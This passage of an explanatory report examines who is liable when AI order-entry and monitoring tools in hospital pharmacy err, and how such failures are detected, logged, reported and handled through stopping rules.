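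Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to clinical claims. A professional who doesn't understand a tool well enough, or doesn't oversee its output, is more likely to be negligent. Refusing to use a good tool may also make negligence more likely, and the taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does without software that is effective at finding tumours. A pharmacist who switched off a well-tested drug-name alert and then missed the hydralazine might face the same criticism.

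Clyde & Co also advises clinicians who use chatbots to record why they chose the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. This is sensible for an occasional difficult question but would be impossible for routine orders. If the Singapore pharmacists spent 30 seconds on such a note for each of their 6,600 daily orders, the notes alone would take 385 hours a week, more than the 310 or so hours they now spend on the whole task. Software would have to keep the record instead, and an automatic log can show that a pharmacist clicked "approve" but not why.

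### The hospital

The woman's claim against the hospital is stronger. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, so if the pharmacist was negligent, the hospital pays. The hospital may also have been negligent, for instance by installing the tool without testing it on the hospital's own medication orders.

A hospital also owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care, which means it can hand part of the work to someone else but remains responsible for the care that person takes. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals) using an outside developer's diagnostic tool. The trust can't escape liability by blaming a defect on the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. Checking medicine orders would seem to be part of that care too.

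According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. This helps patients a good deal, but it probably doesn't guarantee them compensation. A non-delegable duty normally makes a hospital liable for someone else's carelessness, so the woman might still have to show that the developer was careless, even if the trust was not. If nobody could reasonably have prevented the error, she may have no claim in negligence.

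A hospital that has paid damages can ask a court to make the developer contribute, under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. If the damages for the hip are £100,000 and the court finds the developer 60% responsible, the hospital recovers £60,000. The patient doesn't have to wait for that dispute to end, and she doesn't have to sue the hospital first. Keystone Law warns that a patient might sue only the pharmacist, who would then have to decide, with an insurer, whether a claim against the AI company was worth the cost and risk. This is a bigger worry for pharmacists who work independently than for those on a hospital's staff.

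### The developer

The developer has no contract with the woman and has never seen her record. But the taskforce suggests that the developer of scan-reading software may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. A plausible but wrong drug name in a tidy order entry would fit that description well. Hospitals have known for decades that drug names get confused, so a developer would struggle to argue that the error was unforeseeable.

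The company that developed the underlying language model is further removed from the harm. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream. Pinsent Masons points to another part of the statement, under which a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. That is reasonable, but when a hospital makes a tool safer by requiring a pharmacist's approval, it also gives the developer someone else to blame.

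The taskforce cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a case that limits this defence. A woman's breast implant ruptured, and the manufacturer had not adequately warned surgeons of the risk. The Supreme Court of Canada held the manufacturer liable without requiring her to prove that her surgeon would have passed a warning on. By analogy, a developer that knew its tool confused certain names and told nobody couldn't use the pharmacist's approval as a defence.

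Proving carelessness in software is difficult because nobody wrote a line of code that turns hydroxyzine into hydralazine. Mandagere says the taskforce expects courts to look at the developer's training data and how it tested the system's output. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict.

A patient's claim can succeed even when records are missing. English courts can view a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's own breach has made proof difficult, and the taskforce thinks this could apply to a developer that should have logged a tool's inputs but didn't. Experts could also run the dictated order through the same version of the tool 1,000 times. If the tool produced hydralazine 30 times, the developer would struggle to explain why its tests had missed the fault. If it never did, the result would mean little unless the developer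 had kept the version that was running on the day.

Causation is simple in this example, because the tool named a drug and the woman took it. It would be harder to prove if a tool had raised a risk score that influenced a doctor. Where nobody can establish scientifically what would have happened without the tool, the taskforce thinks a court might draw on *Fairchild* (2002). In that case, the House of Lords let workers with an asbestos cancer succeed by showing that an employer had materially increased their risk. Courts have kept this exception to the usual rules on causation narrow.

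The woman would not have to prove carelessness in a product liability claim, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes a producer liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. But the Act covers goods, and software on its own doesn't fit easily into that category. Clyde & Co thinks that radiology equipment containing AI might count as a product and that a clinician's chatbot might not. The same reasoning would cover software in an infusion pump and exclude the order-entry tool, though an error in either could result in her getting too much of the wrong drug. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, plans to consult on the definition of a product later in 2026.

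### The new European rules

The European Union has settled that point in its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If the hospital were in Ireland and had bought a new tool after that date, the woman would have to prove that the tool was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless.

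The directive also makes those facts easier to prove. Under Article 9, a claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can get a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the developer fails to comply, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements that protect against that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

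Article 13 also prevents a developer from reducing its liability to the patient by arguing that a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm. The pharmacist's approval would therefore not lower the woman's compensation, though the developer might recover some of it from the hospital afterwards. Article 15 prevents the developer from excluding its liability to her by contract. English law already stops businesses from excluding liability for personal injury caused by their negligence. In Utah, by contrast, Doctronic's terms of service cap damages.

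The directive leaves open what counts as a defect in a tool that is bound to be wrong occasionally. It treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A developer whose tool gets one entry in 5,000 wrong might argue that human typists do worse and that nobody is entitled to perfection. The woman's lawyers could answer that people are entitled to expect order-entry software to enter the drug the doctor named. If courts accept the developer's argument, strict liability for AI may turn into a dispute about average performance that looks much like negligence. The directive also applies only to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it gives the woman no new claim against the hospital or the pharmacist.

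California has taken a narrower step. Its Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault. A Californian hospital couldn't argue that the tool chose hydralazine by itself, but it could argue that the pharmacist should have noticed. The law doesn't settle how much of the blame the pharmacist should bear.

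### What courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on a case like the woman's. In July 2026, Keystone Law knew of no reported clinical negligence case against a pharmacist over AI, so lawyers have been reasoning from other fields.

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court in England strongly criticised lawyers who had relied on false citations, and held that lawyers must verify the cases they cite, whatever tool produced them. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made an airline compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In California, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI says the chatbot directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times.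 That case may clarify what duties the developer of a general-purpose chatbot owes, but no professional stood between the model and the person harmed.

The decided cases support the view that people can't hand their responsibility to software. But they are weak guides to the hydralazine order because checking was easy in both cases. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a judgment exists, and an airline knows its own refund policy. Neither court had to decide how much care a person can reasonably take when checking the hundredth plausible entry of the morning.

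### Crumple zones and liability sinks

This problem's best-known name comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, despite having little control over what happened. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame even though a control-panel light had misled them about an open valve.

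British health professionals now use the term "liability sink" for a professional who takes the legal blame for a system's error without having had real control over it. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) describes a June 2026 paper that uses the term, published by Medical Protection, which defends doctors and dentists against claims. A doctor may face a negligence claim for rejecting a tool's good advice or following its bad advice. Medical Protection wants Parliament to change the law.

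Pharmacists have heard the same warning from the Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA), the trade union that had objected to software bypassing the clinical check. In its August 2026 guidance, the union asks for a "professional in the loop" who keeps active oversight and stays accountable. AI may influence a decision, the PDA (2026) says, but can't take responsibility for it. Bone (2026) reports in *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association* that Mark DasGupta, the union's director of professional development, repeated the concern at the Pharmacy Show on 11 October. He said that pharmacists risked becoming liability sinks while regulation was at an early stage. The show had advertised his session as covering a growing gap between professional responsibility and control of the system.

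The union's own advice shows how wide that gap can be. The PDA's *AI uses in healthcare* (2026), the first document in the series, tells pharmacists to identify where AI enters their work, learn how their employer approved it and avoid unvalidated systems. It also warns that AI may influence care in ways that aren't visible. A locum hired for one day can't investigate how every program on the computer was procured. The guidance is still useful to a pharmacist who wants grounds for refusing to use a tool. But if a pharmacist ignores it, a claimant's lawyer could quote it as evidence of what a careful colleague would have done.

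Holding pharmacists personally accountable has several advantages. The pharmacist is the last person who can stop the hydralazine, and the risk of losing their registration gives them a reason to read the order properly. The patient gets a named person who must explain the decision, probably better than a company's legal department would. The GPhC doesn't regulate AI tools, so if pharmacists could answer a complaint by saying that the software had suggested the decision, the regulator would have nobody left to question. Pharmacists who answer for the result can also insist on enough time to check it.

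Defenders can add that the law requires only reasonable care. A pharmacist who checks properly but misses an error that colleagues would also have missed is not negligent. The dilemma Medical Protection describes is therefore less severe than it sounds, because courts consider whether a decision was defensible when the clinician made it, not simply whether the tool turned out to be right. In *AI in the NHS*, the law firm JMW calls such fears misplaced, arguing that the law has adapted to new surgical and diagnostic techniques before and that clinicians must verify a tool's advice with their own judgement.

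The case against blaming pharmacists, even those who make mistakes, is that others control much of the risk. The hospital decides how many orders a pharmacist must check in an hour, and the developer controls what the screen shows and how often the tool is wrong. In the hypothetical pharmacy where the tool wrote 10 wrong entries in 10,000, pharmacists caught eight and missed two. Investigators who start from an injury would consider only the two misses. Even experienced mammogram readers did much worse when AI misled them, so the threat of punishment is unlikely to eliminate misses. *Accidental injustice*, an article in *Future Healthcare Journal*, concludes that clinicians in England and Wales would probably be held solely negligent for harm from software defects, even though the software contributes to the decision.

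That prediction seems too gloomy for hospital staff, whose employer would normally pay. It is more convincing about discipline, because an employer can pay a pharmacist's damages but can't serve the suspension, and no regulator can strike a model off a register. It is probably fairest to hold pharmacists responsible for the checks they had the time and information to make. A pharmacist who approved hydralazine for itching would be at fault if the screen showed that the drug was for itching. If the screen gave no reason and the pharmacist had only 24 seconds to check, the fault would lie mainly with whoever designed the screen and set the time limit. An engineer who seals AI-drafted plans usually has weaker grounds for complaint, because engineers have more say over how long the review takes.

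### RaDonda Vaught

A case that didn't involve AI shows how far individual blame can go. On 26 December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ordered Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old who was anxious about a scan. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, went to get it from an electronic dispensing cabinet. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services described what happened next in a federal inspection report completed in November 2018.

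Vaught couldn't find Versed under the patient's name. She switched the cabinet to its override mode, typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list. The cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam, and the drug she took was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Vecuronium comes as a powder and Versed as a liquid, and the vial's cap carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. Vaught mixed the powder, injected it and left. Staff later found Murphey unresponsive, and she died the next day.

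The inspectors also found that the hospital had no adequate policy on monitoring patients after such a drug and had not reported the death to the state as the rules required. The hospital had to submit a plan of correction to keep its Medicare funding.

Tennessee's health department at first took no action against Vaught's licence. It later reversed that decision, and the state nursing board revoked the licence in July 2021. Prosecutors charged only Vaught. In March 2022 a Nashville jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation that May.

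Vaught was more than a crumple zone, because she had the vial in her hand and reading it would have saved Murphey's life. But the cabinet released a paralysing drug after she typed just two letters, the same kind of mistake as those in the pick-lists that Galanter's team studied. Requiring a longer search term, or keeping paralysing drugs in a separate locked pack, would have protected every later patient, while convicting one nurse protected only those she might have treated. The public penalties were also very uneven, as Vaught got a criminal record and the hospital got a correction plan.

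The Vaught case shows that each authority can deal with the part of an event within its own powers, and that the results may not divide the blame fairly. It doesn't show that a court would convict a pharmacist like the one who approved the hydralazine, because that pharmacist had fewer warnings than Vaught did. No cap was marked "paralysing agent", and the entry looked like every other entry.

### What 761 respondents told the commission

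Britain's National Commission on AI in healthcare asked about liability in a call for evidence that closed in February 2026. It received 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals. In each main group of respondents, between 77% and 88% thought the legal framework was insufficient or had gaps (MHRA, 2026).

| Group | Existing laws are unfit for AI | Existing laws mostly work but leave gaps |
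|---|---|---|
| Patients and the public | 75% | Not stated |
| Healthcare professionals | 50% | 36% |
| Healthcare providers | 49% | 33% |
| Industry | Not stated | 62% |

Another 14% of industry respondents thought existing law sufficient. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* overstates the dissatisfaction by describing the 77% to 88% as people who found the framework insufficient or saw "significant gaps". The milder option on the form said that existing laws work for most cases and leave uncertainty in some, which is close to what the taskforce concluded five months later. People also chose whether to respond, so the percentages describe those with an interest in the subject and can't be generalised to all patients or pharmacists.

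The commission also asked who should be liable when a professional overrides a tool that was right, and when a professional follows one that was wrong. Some respondents chose the professional who makes the final decision, some the provider that deploys the tool, and others the manufacturer. They agreed more widely that liability should be shared and should reflect what each party controls. One healthcare professional wrote that liability should depend on control, reasonable reliance and the adequacy of safeguards, and should not default to individual clinicians.

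The commission recommended shared responsibility in its final report in September, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It also said that professionals need clarity about their own responsibilities. In a Pharmaceutical Journal editorial, *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*, Marshall (2026) replied that the journal had told pharmacists the same thing more than 18 months earlier.

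### Matching liability with control

The division of liability determines who has a financial reason to prevent the next injury. Suppose the developer could spend £200,000 to stop the tool confusing drug names, and that this would prevent five injuries worth £100,000 each. The repair is worth making because it would prevent £500,000 of harm. If courts usually put 10% of the liability on the developer, the repair saves it only £50,000, and it may not bother. At 60%, the repair saves it £300,000, which is a good reason to act. At 100%, the hospital would lose its financial reason to give pharmacists time to check the tool's output.

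A hospital and a developer can agree in advance how to divide losses by using an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover certain losses. Clyde & Co calls robust indemnities crucial, since a hospital with a non-delegable duty will probably have to pay the patient first. If the developer caps its indemnity at the £80,000 annual fee and the five injuries cost £500,000, the hospital still bears £420,000. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but an independent pharmacy will probably have to accept the standard terms.

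Insurance also has gaps. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI", where a policy neither clearly covers nor excludes losses from AI-assisted decisions. The Insurance Act 2015 also requires buyers to present the risk fairly, and Keystone Law points out that an insurer may reduce or withdraw cover if a buyer left out something material. A pharmacist who never mentioned the order-entry tool could find this out only after the woman's fall, when they need the cover. Pharmacists should therefore ask their insurer about each tool before they use it. This is a small task if they know which tools they are using, but the PDA's guidance suggests that many pharmacists don't know.

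Enterprise liability would make the organisation liable for harm from its tools without asking which employee was careless. English hospitals are already close to this through vicarious liability and the non-delegable duty. Full enterprise liability would spare the woman from having to prove negligence, and would place the cost on the body that chooses the tool, sets the workload and can negotiate with the developer. The objection is that hospitals have no more control over the software's inner workings than pharmacists do, so they would still need a realistic way to recover money from developers. Public hospitals would also be paying from funds meant for treatment.

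No-fault compensation pays injured people without deciding who was to blame. In New Zealand, a public insurer called the Accident Compensation Corporation covers injuries caused by treatment, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensatory damages. The woman would need to show that the hydralazine injured her and that the injury wasn't an ordinary consequence of treatment, but she wouldn't need 1,000 test runs of the software. *Accidental injustice* proposes a similar scheme for AI in Britain, with the parties contributing to a risk pool.

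Such a pool need not cost much. If 2 wrong entries in 10,000 reach patients, as in the earlier example, and 1% of those cause an injury worth £100,000 on average, the pool would need 20p an order. It could charge each developer according to its record, so that one that halved its error rate would pay 10p. This would answer the usual criticism of a flat charge, which is that developers have no reason to improve if careless companies pay the same as careful ones. It would work only if hospitals counted and reported errors, including those that no patient complained about.

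## How are failures detected, reported and corrected?

In June 2025, staff at Erlanger Baroness hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, noticed a nurse anaesthetist slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed while on duty. He failed a drug test, and the hospital fired him. He later told state investigators that since March he had been taking fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, left over from operations. By June he was using it every day.

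Hospitals look for missing drugs by comparing data from medication cabinets with patients' records. Erlanger, the hospital where the nurse worked, already had an AI product for this, Wolters Kluwer's Sentri7, which should have caught him. When Erlanger audited four months of the nurse's records, it found that Sentri7 had failed to flag missing drugs about five times. It also found other discrepancies that the software should have flagged, according to an order from the Tennessee Board of Nursing. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, which HealthDay (2026) also carried on 9 June, was the first report of the failure.

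American hospitals don't have to tell anyone that they use such software or that it has malfunctioned. They must report stolen drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but those reports are confidential and don't have to mention AI. The Erlanger failure became public only because the state released the nursing board's order among its routine disciplinary records. Two state agencies told reporters they had no other documents about it.

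Nobody has established why the software missed the thefts. The nursing board wrote that Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at Erlanger. A Wolters Kluwer executive, speaking generally, said the product has no learning phase because the company trains it on nine to 12 months of a new hospital's past data. The company declined to discuss Erlanger but said it remained confident in its software. Terri Vidals, the founder of Rxpert Solutions, suspected user error because monitoring leftover fentanyl is such a basic task for the software. Jacob Smith, a drug-security pharmacist at Johns Hopkins Medicine, has found these products less effective in operating theatres, where staff dispense and record drugs differently.

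In an earlier study, from 2022, the software searched two years of data from 10 hospitals and found all 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs, between a week and a year and a half sooner than people had. The lead author worked for the company that then owned the product. The test included only thieves whom people had eventually caught, so it couldn't show how many others the software would miss. Finding all 22 is also compatible with a true detection rate of about 87%, because the sample was so small.

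### Why failures go unseen

A missed error produces no alert, so the order looks the same as a correct one. In the hypothetical pharmacy with the drug-name tool, one order in 10,000 had a mismatch that passed without an alert, and pharmacists caught 60% of those. At that rate, a hospital with 500 orders a day would let one mismatch through about every 50 days, or one in every 25,000 orders.

The tool's behavior can also change without anyone at the hospital noticing. A developer might replace the model without changing the screen. Or the software might stay the same while the patients or the data change, which is known as drift. Suppose doctors start copying old diagnoses into each new record. The drug-name tool will then find a matching diagnosis for more of the wrong drugs and raise fewer alerts, which pharmacists would probably welcome rather than question.

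A weekly count of alerts can reveal some failures with little effort. At 3,500 orders a week and an alert rate of about 2%, the hospital should expect around 70 alerts, and chance alone would rarely take the count below 45 or above 95. A broken data feed would show up within days. But only about three of those 70 alerts are for real mismatches, so the count would hardly change if the tool stopped detecting real errors altogether. The hospital has to plant errors to measure how well the tool detects them.

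ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, has won a contract from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to track how AI devices perform in use. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 of these devices. In its December announcement, ECRI (2026) said it would analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals, test some devices in its laboratory and publish the results through an online tool. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that a device can behave differently across hospitals, patients and ways of working. That is reasonable to expect, and the project should show how large the differences are. But ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the results will come too late for a hospital buying a tool now.

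Even when staff notice an error, they may report it accurately without mentioning the tool, as when a pharmacist writes "wrong drug dispensed, patient fell." Unless the form has a field for software or the order is marked as AI-written, nobody reading the report will connect it with similar errors on other wards. All three drug-theft experts whom reporters interviewed about Erlanger said they had never seen an AI failure like the one there documented publicly.

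### What a log has to contain

A hospital would need a log to reconstruct a case like that of the woman with the rash, whose dictated order for hydroxyzine became hydralazine. Without one, it has only the signed order, which would look the same if the doctor had said the wrong name.

| What to log | In this case | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The recorded dictation and any patient data the tool read | Whether the doctor named the right drug |
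| Output | The entry as the tool first wrote it, with any warning | Whether the tool made the error or someone edited the entry later |
| Version | The model, its settings and instructions, and its drug list | Whether other patients' orders went through the same software |
| What the user saw | The screen as it appeared to the doctor and the pharmacist | Whether the words "for itching" were visible |
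| What the user did | Pages opened, changes made, time taken, approval | Whether anyone looked at the source |

The same five items would probably have settled the dispute over Erlanger. The inputs would show whether Sentri7 ever received data from the surgery centre. The version and settings would show whether the software was still learning, and the record of what users saw would show whether the software raised an alert that someone dismissed.

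Text logs take up little space. At 10 kilobytes an order, a hospital with the Singapore pharmacists' 6,600 orders a day would produce about 24 gigabytes a year, enough to fit on a memory stick. Recordings and screen images take more space. Privacy and trust are bigger concerns than storage: the logs contain patients' details, which affects privacy, and they show how long each pharmacist's work takes, which affects trust.

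Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep them for at least six months. A patient in England usually has three years to bring an injury claim, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months may have none left to examine when she complains. The hospital should also get the developer to agree to keep old versions of the model, because a recorded version number is of little use if nobody can run that version again.

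### Where a report goes

The main reporting systems cover different events, and an AI error can fall outside all the compulsory ones.

| System | Who reports | What they report | To whom, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if repeated | The FDA, usually within 30 days |
| FDA device reports | Hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions alone | The manufacturer, and for deaths also the FDA, within 10 working days |
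| British device reports | Manufacturers; health staff may report voluntarily | Serious incidents | The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, usually within 15 days for manufacturers |
| Article 73 of the AI Act | Developers of high-risk AI | Serious incidents, but for medical devices only breaches of fundamental rights | A national authority, usually within 15 days |
| ECRI's network | Anyone in health care, voluntarily | Any suspected AI error, including near misses | ECRI, with no deadline |

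Medical-device reporting systems cover only products regulated as devices. If a drug-name alert counts as exempt decision support, nobody has to file a device report when it fails. Sentri7's drug-theft function monitors staff and stock, so it probably falls outside the device rules too. Even for a regulated device, it may not be clear from the description of an event whether the software's output contributed to it.

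artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the text of the European duty. A developer must report within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, or within 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which could include a water supply. The developer may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, but it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before it has told the authorities. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the developer immediately, which the European Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

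The exception for medical devices makes Article 73 much less useful to hospitals. If the order-entry tool were a medical device, its manufacturer would have to report the woman's broken hip under the EU's device regulation but not under Article 73, because an injury isn't in itself a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. This saves companies from reporting the same event twice, but the authorities collecting AI reports won't hear about most injuries from AI devices.

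Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the duty to report under Article 73. The regulation that postponed much of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not list Article 73 among the postponed parts, but it does postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. The duty to report has therefore formally begun before the definition it depends on applies, and developers could reasonably argue that they have nothing to report yet. Systems already on the market by the postponed dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

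The European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, with a reporting template, in September 2025. Its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), gives early detection of risks as one aim of the reporting duty. Early detection is difficult if reporting starts only after a serious incident. ECRI's voluntary network also accepts reports of errors that someone caught in time, which are more common than serious incidents and do less damage.

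ECRI has run a reporting network for medical devices since 1972 and extended it to AI errors on 25 August 2026. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI (2026) says its clinicians and engineers investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard. By November it had begun receiving AI reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

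ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. About 11 people (9%) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is small, and the results don't give an error rate because nobody counted the tools' outputs. If a third of the people responsible for safety can't say whether they have seen a wrong output, their hospitals are probably not recording such errors well.

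Incident reports are useful for discovering kinds of failure, but more reports alone would not make them a good way to compare tools or hospitals. Suppose one hospital files 12 AI reports in a year in which it used its tool 600,000 times, and another files three after 50,000 uses. The first hospital looks worse by count, but its rate is 2 per 100,000 uses and the second's is 6. The first hospital's staff may also be more willing to report. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites data from the Office of Inspector General, a US government watchdog, showing that about half of patient-safety events go unreported.

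England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates some of these failures. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB asks for easy ways for patients and staff to raise concerns, and supports the national commission's call to regulate AI throughout its use. It has also begun investigating software that listens to hospital consultations and turns them into notes, the kind of tool ECRI's respondents encountered most often.

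### One wrong order, from discovery to repair

When the woman arrives at the emergency department with a broken hip, a doctor finds hydralazine on her medication list and asks why she takes it. Staff should first stop the drug, treat her and check her blood pressure. Someone should also copy the log straight away, before automatic deletion or a developer update removes the evidence.

The hospital must then tell her. In England, a statutory duty of candour requires it to inform patients of serious harm as soon as reasonably practicable and to apologise. A useful explanation would say that the software entered the wrong drug, that two people approved it, and that the hospital is looking for other cases. "A medication error occurred" would be true but would leave out the software's error, which might affect other patients.

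If an AI tool enters hydralazine for a patient who needed hydroxyzine, it may have made the same mistake with other patients. Suppose the tool has written 40,000 entries since its last update, and 120 of them are for one of these two drugs. Comparing each with its recording takes two minutes, so a pharmacist can check them all in four hours, and the hospital can phone any affected patients that day. The hospital should search for both names because the tool may also have entered hydroxyzine for someone who needed hydralazine to control high blood pressure. A search for this pair won't find other mix-ups, so the pharmacist should also review a sample of entries for other drugs with similar names.

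An engineering firm has fewer projects, so it can list the affected ones more easily, but a contractor may already have poured the concrete. If one set of AI-drafted plans lacks a safety valve, the firm has to review every other set drafted with the same software version, including those for finished structures. The firm could identify those plans from the file that North Carolina's engineering board recommends.

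Meanwhile, the hospital should stop the tool from writing any entries until it understands the fault, since the problem could extend beyond two drugs. It can leave the drug-name alerts on if they work separately and have passed their own tests, because they still prevent errors. If the investigation shows that the fault is limited to certain names, the hospital could have people type the entries containing those names and let the tool write the rest.

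Schabacker said at a conference in November that health systems should settle who has authority over such decisions before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management divides that authority into overriding a tool in an individual case, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to use again. Any pharmacist should be able to override the tool. The senior pharmacist on duty should be able to suspend it at any hour without consulting a committee or the developer. Restoring it can wait for people who have seen the test results, including someone whose budget doesn't depend on the time the tool saves.

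If the investigators replay the dictation through the same version of the tool and it gets the drug wrong 3% of the time, they should also ask why two people missed the error. Fixing the model won't make people more likely to catch the next plausible error. If the pharmacist's screen cut off the words "for itching", the hospital can fix that without the developer.

After the developer's repair, 100 test runs without an error would be fairly good evidence of improvement, but not proof that the tool was safe. A tool that still failed 3% of the time would pass all 100 runs only about 5% of the time (0.97^100). By the 3/n rule, showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 error-free runs, which a computer can do overnight. Those runs should use recordings from many speakers, because 3,000 repeats of one doctor's sentence test only that sentence. The hospital should also repeat its original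 tests on other drugs, in case the repair introduced new mistakes. It could then restore the tool on one ward, with a person comparing every entry with the recording, before allowing it elsewhere.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule sets out, before a tool goes into use, which result will lead to its suspension. Under the 70% limit suggested earlier for the drug-name tool, the hospital would suspend the alerts if the tool flagged fewer than 35 of 50 planted mismatches in a month. On the earlier assumptions about pharmacists' behaviour, the tool does more good than harm if it flags more than about 57% of mismatches. The limit should be high enough to catch a fall to that level, but low enough that an unlucky month doesn't remove a useful tool. The hospital could also set a warning level of 40, below which it would investigate but leave the alerts on.

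| True share of mismatches flagged | Chance of a result below 40 (investigate) | Chance of a result below 35 (suspend) |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as at the start | 1% | Almost none |
| 75% | 74% | 16% |
| 57%, the break-even point | Over 99% | 96% |

With both levels, a moderate decline would probably start an investigation within a month, and a serious one would almost certainly suspend the alerts. A single level would work badly for one of these purposes. For example, if the hospital suspended the tool at 40, it would usually lose one that still flags 75% of mismatches and prevents more errors than it causes.

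Some events should trigger suspension the first time they happen, such as a wrong entry for a drug that paralyses the muscles. Waiting for a statistically convincing number of those errors would be indefensible. An unannounced change of model could also trigger suspension, because the earlier test results would no longer apply to the software in use.

The argument against fixed rules is that nobody can foresee every circumstance. A tool might fail its monthly test because someone wrote unrealistic test orders, and suspending it would expose patients to errors it would have caught. A committee could let a named person lift a suspension after recording a reason. The rule would still be useful because suspension would be automatic and someone would have to justify turning the tool back on.

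### Working without the tool

A stopping rule is of little use if the pharmacy can't function without the tool. Suppose the hospital with 500 orders a day suspends the alerts for a month, during which it would receive about 15,000 orders, 15 of them with mismatches. With the tool, about 1.3 of those mismatches would have reached patients. Without it, three would get through if pharmacists still catch 80%, and six if they have come to rely on the alerts and now catch only 60%. The harm from suspension therefore depends largely on whether staff have kept up their own skills.

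Switching off a tool that writes orders creates a different problem, because staff then have to type the orders themselves. If the tool saves 30 seconds an order, a hospital that handles 500 orders a day will need about four extra hours of staff time each day without it. A hospital that has already cut those hours from its rota may keep a faulty tool running because it has no one to do the typing.

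A hospital may also lose the tool without choosing to. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) ranks being unprepared for a sudden loss of electronic systems second among the year's hazards. Pharmacists could practise by working one shift a month without the tool and reviewing some planted errors during that shift. This would use some of the time the tool saves, but the hospital would learn how many errors pharmacists still catch unaided and find practical gaps, such as a ward where nobody remembers how to enter an order by hand.

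### Slips, shortcuts and recklessness

Most of these measures depend on people admitting mistakes. Just culture is an approach to errors that holds the organisation responsible for the systems it designs and employees responsible for their choices. Pharmacy Times' *Just Culture Meets AI* describes it as shared accountability, in which staff are also expected to report mistakes and weaknesses in the system.

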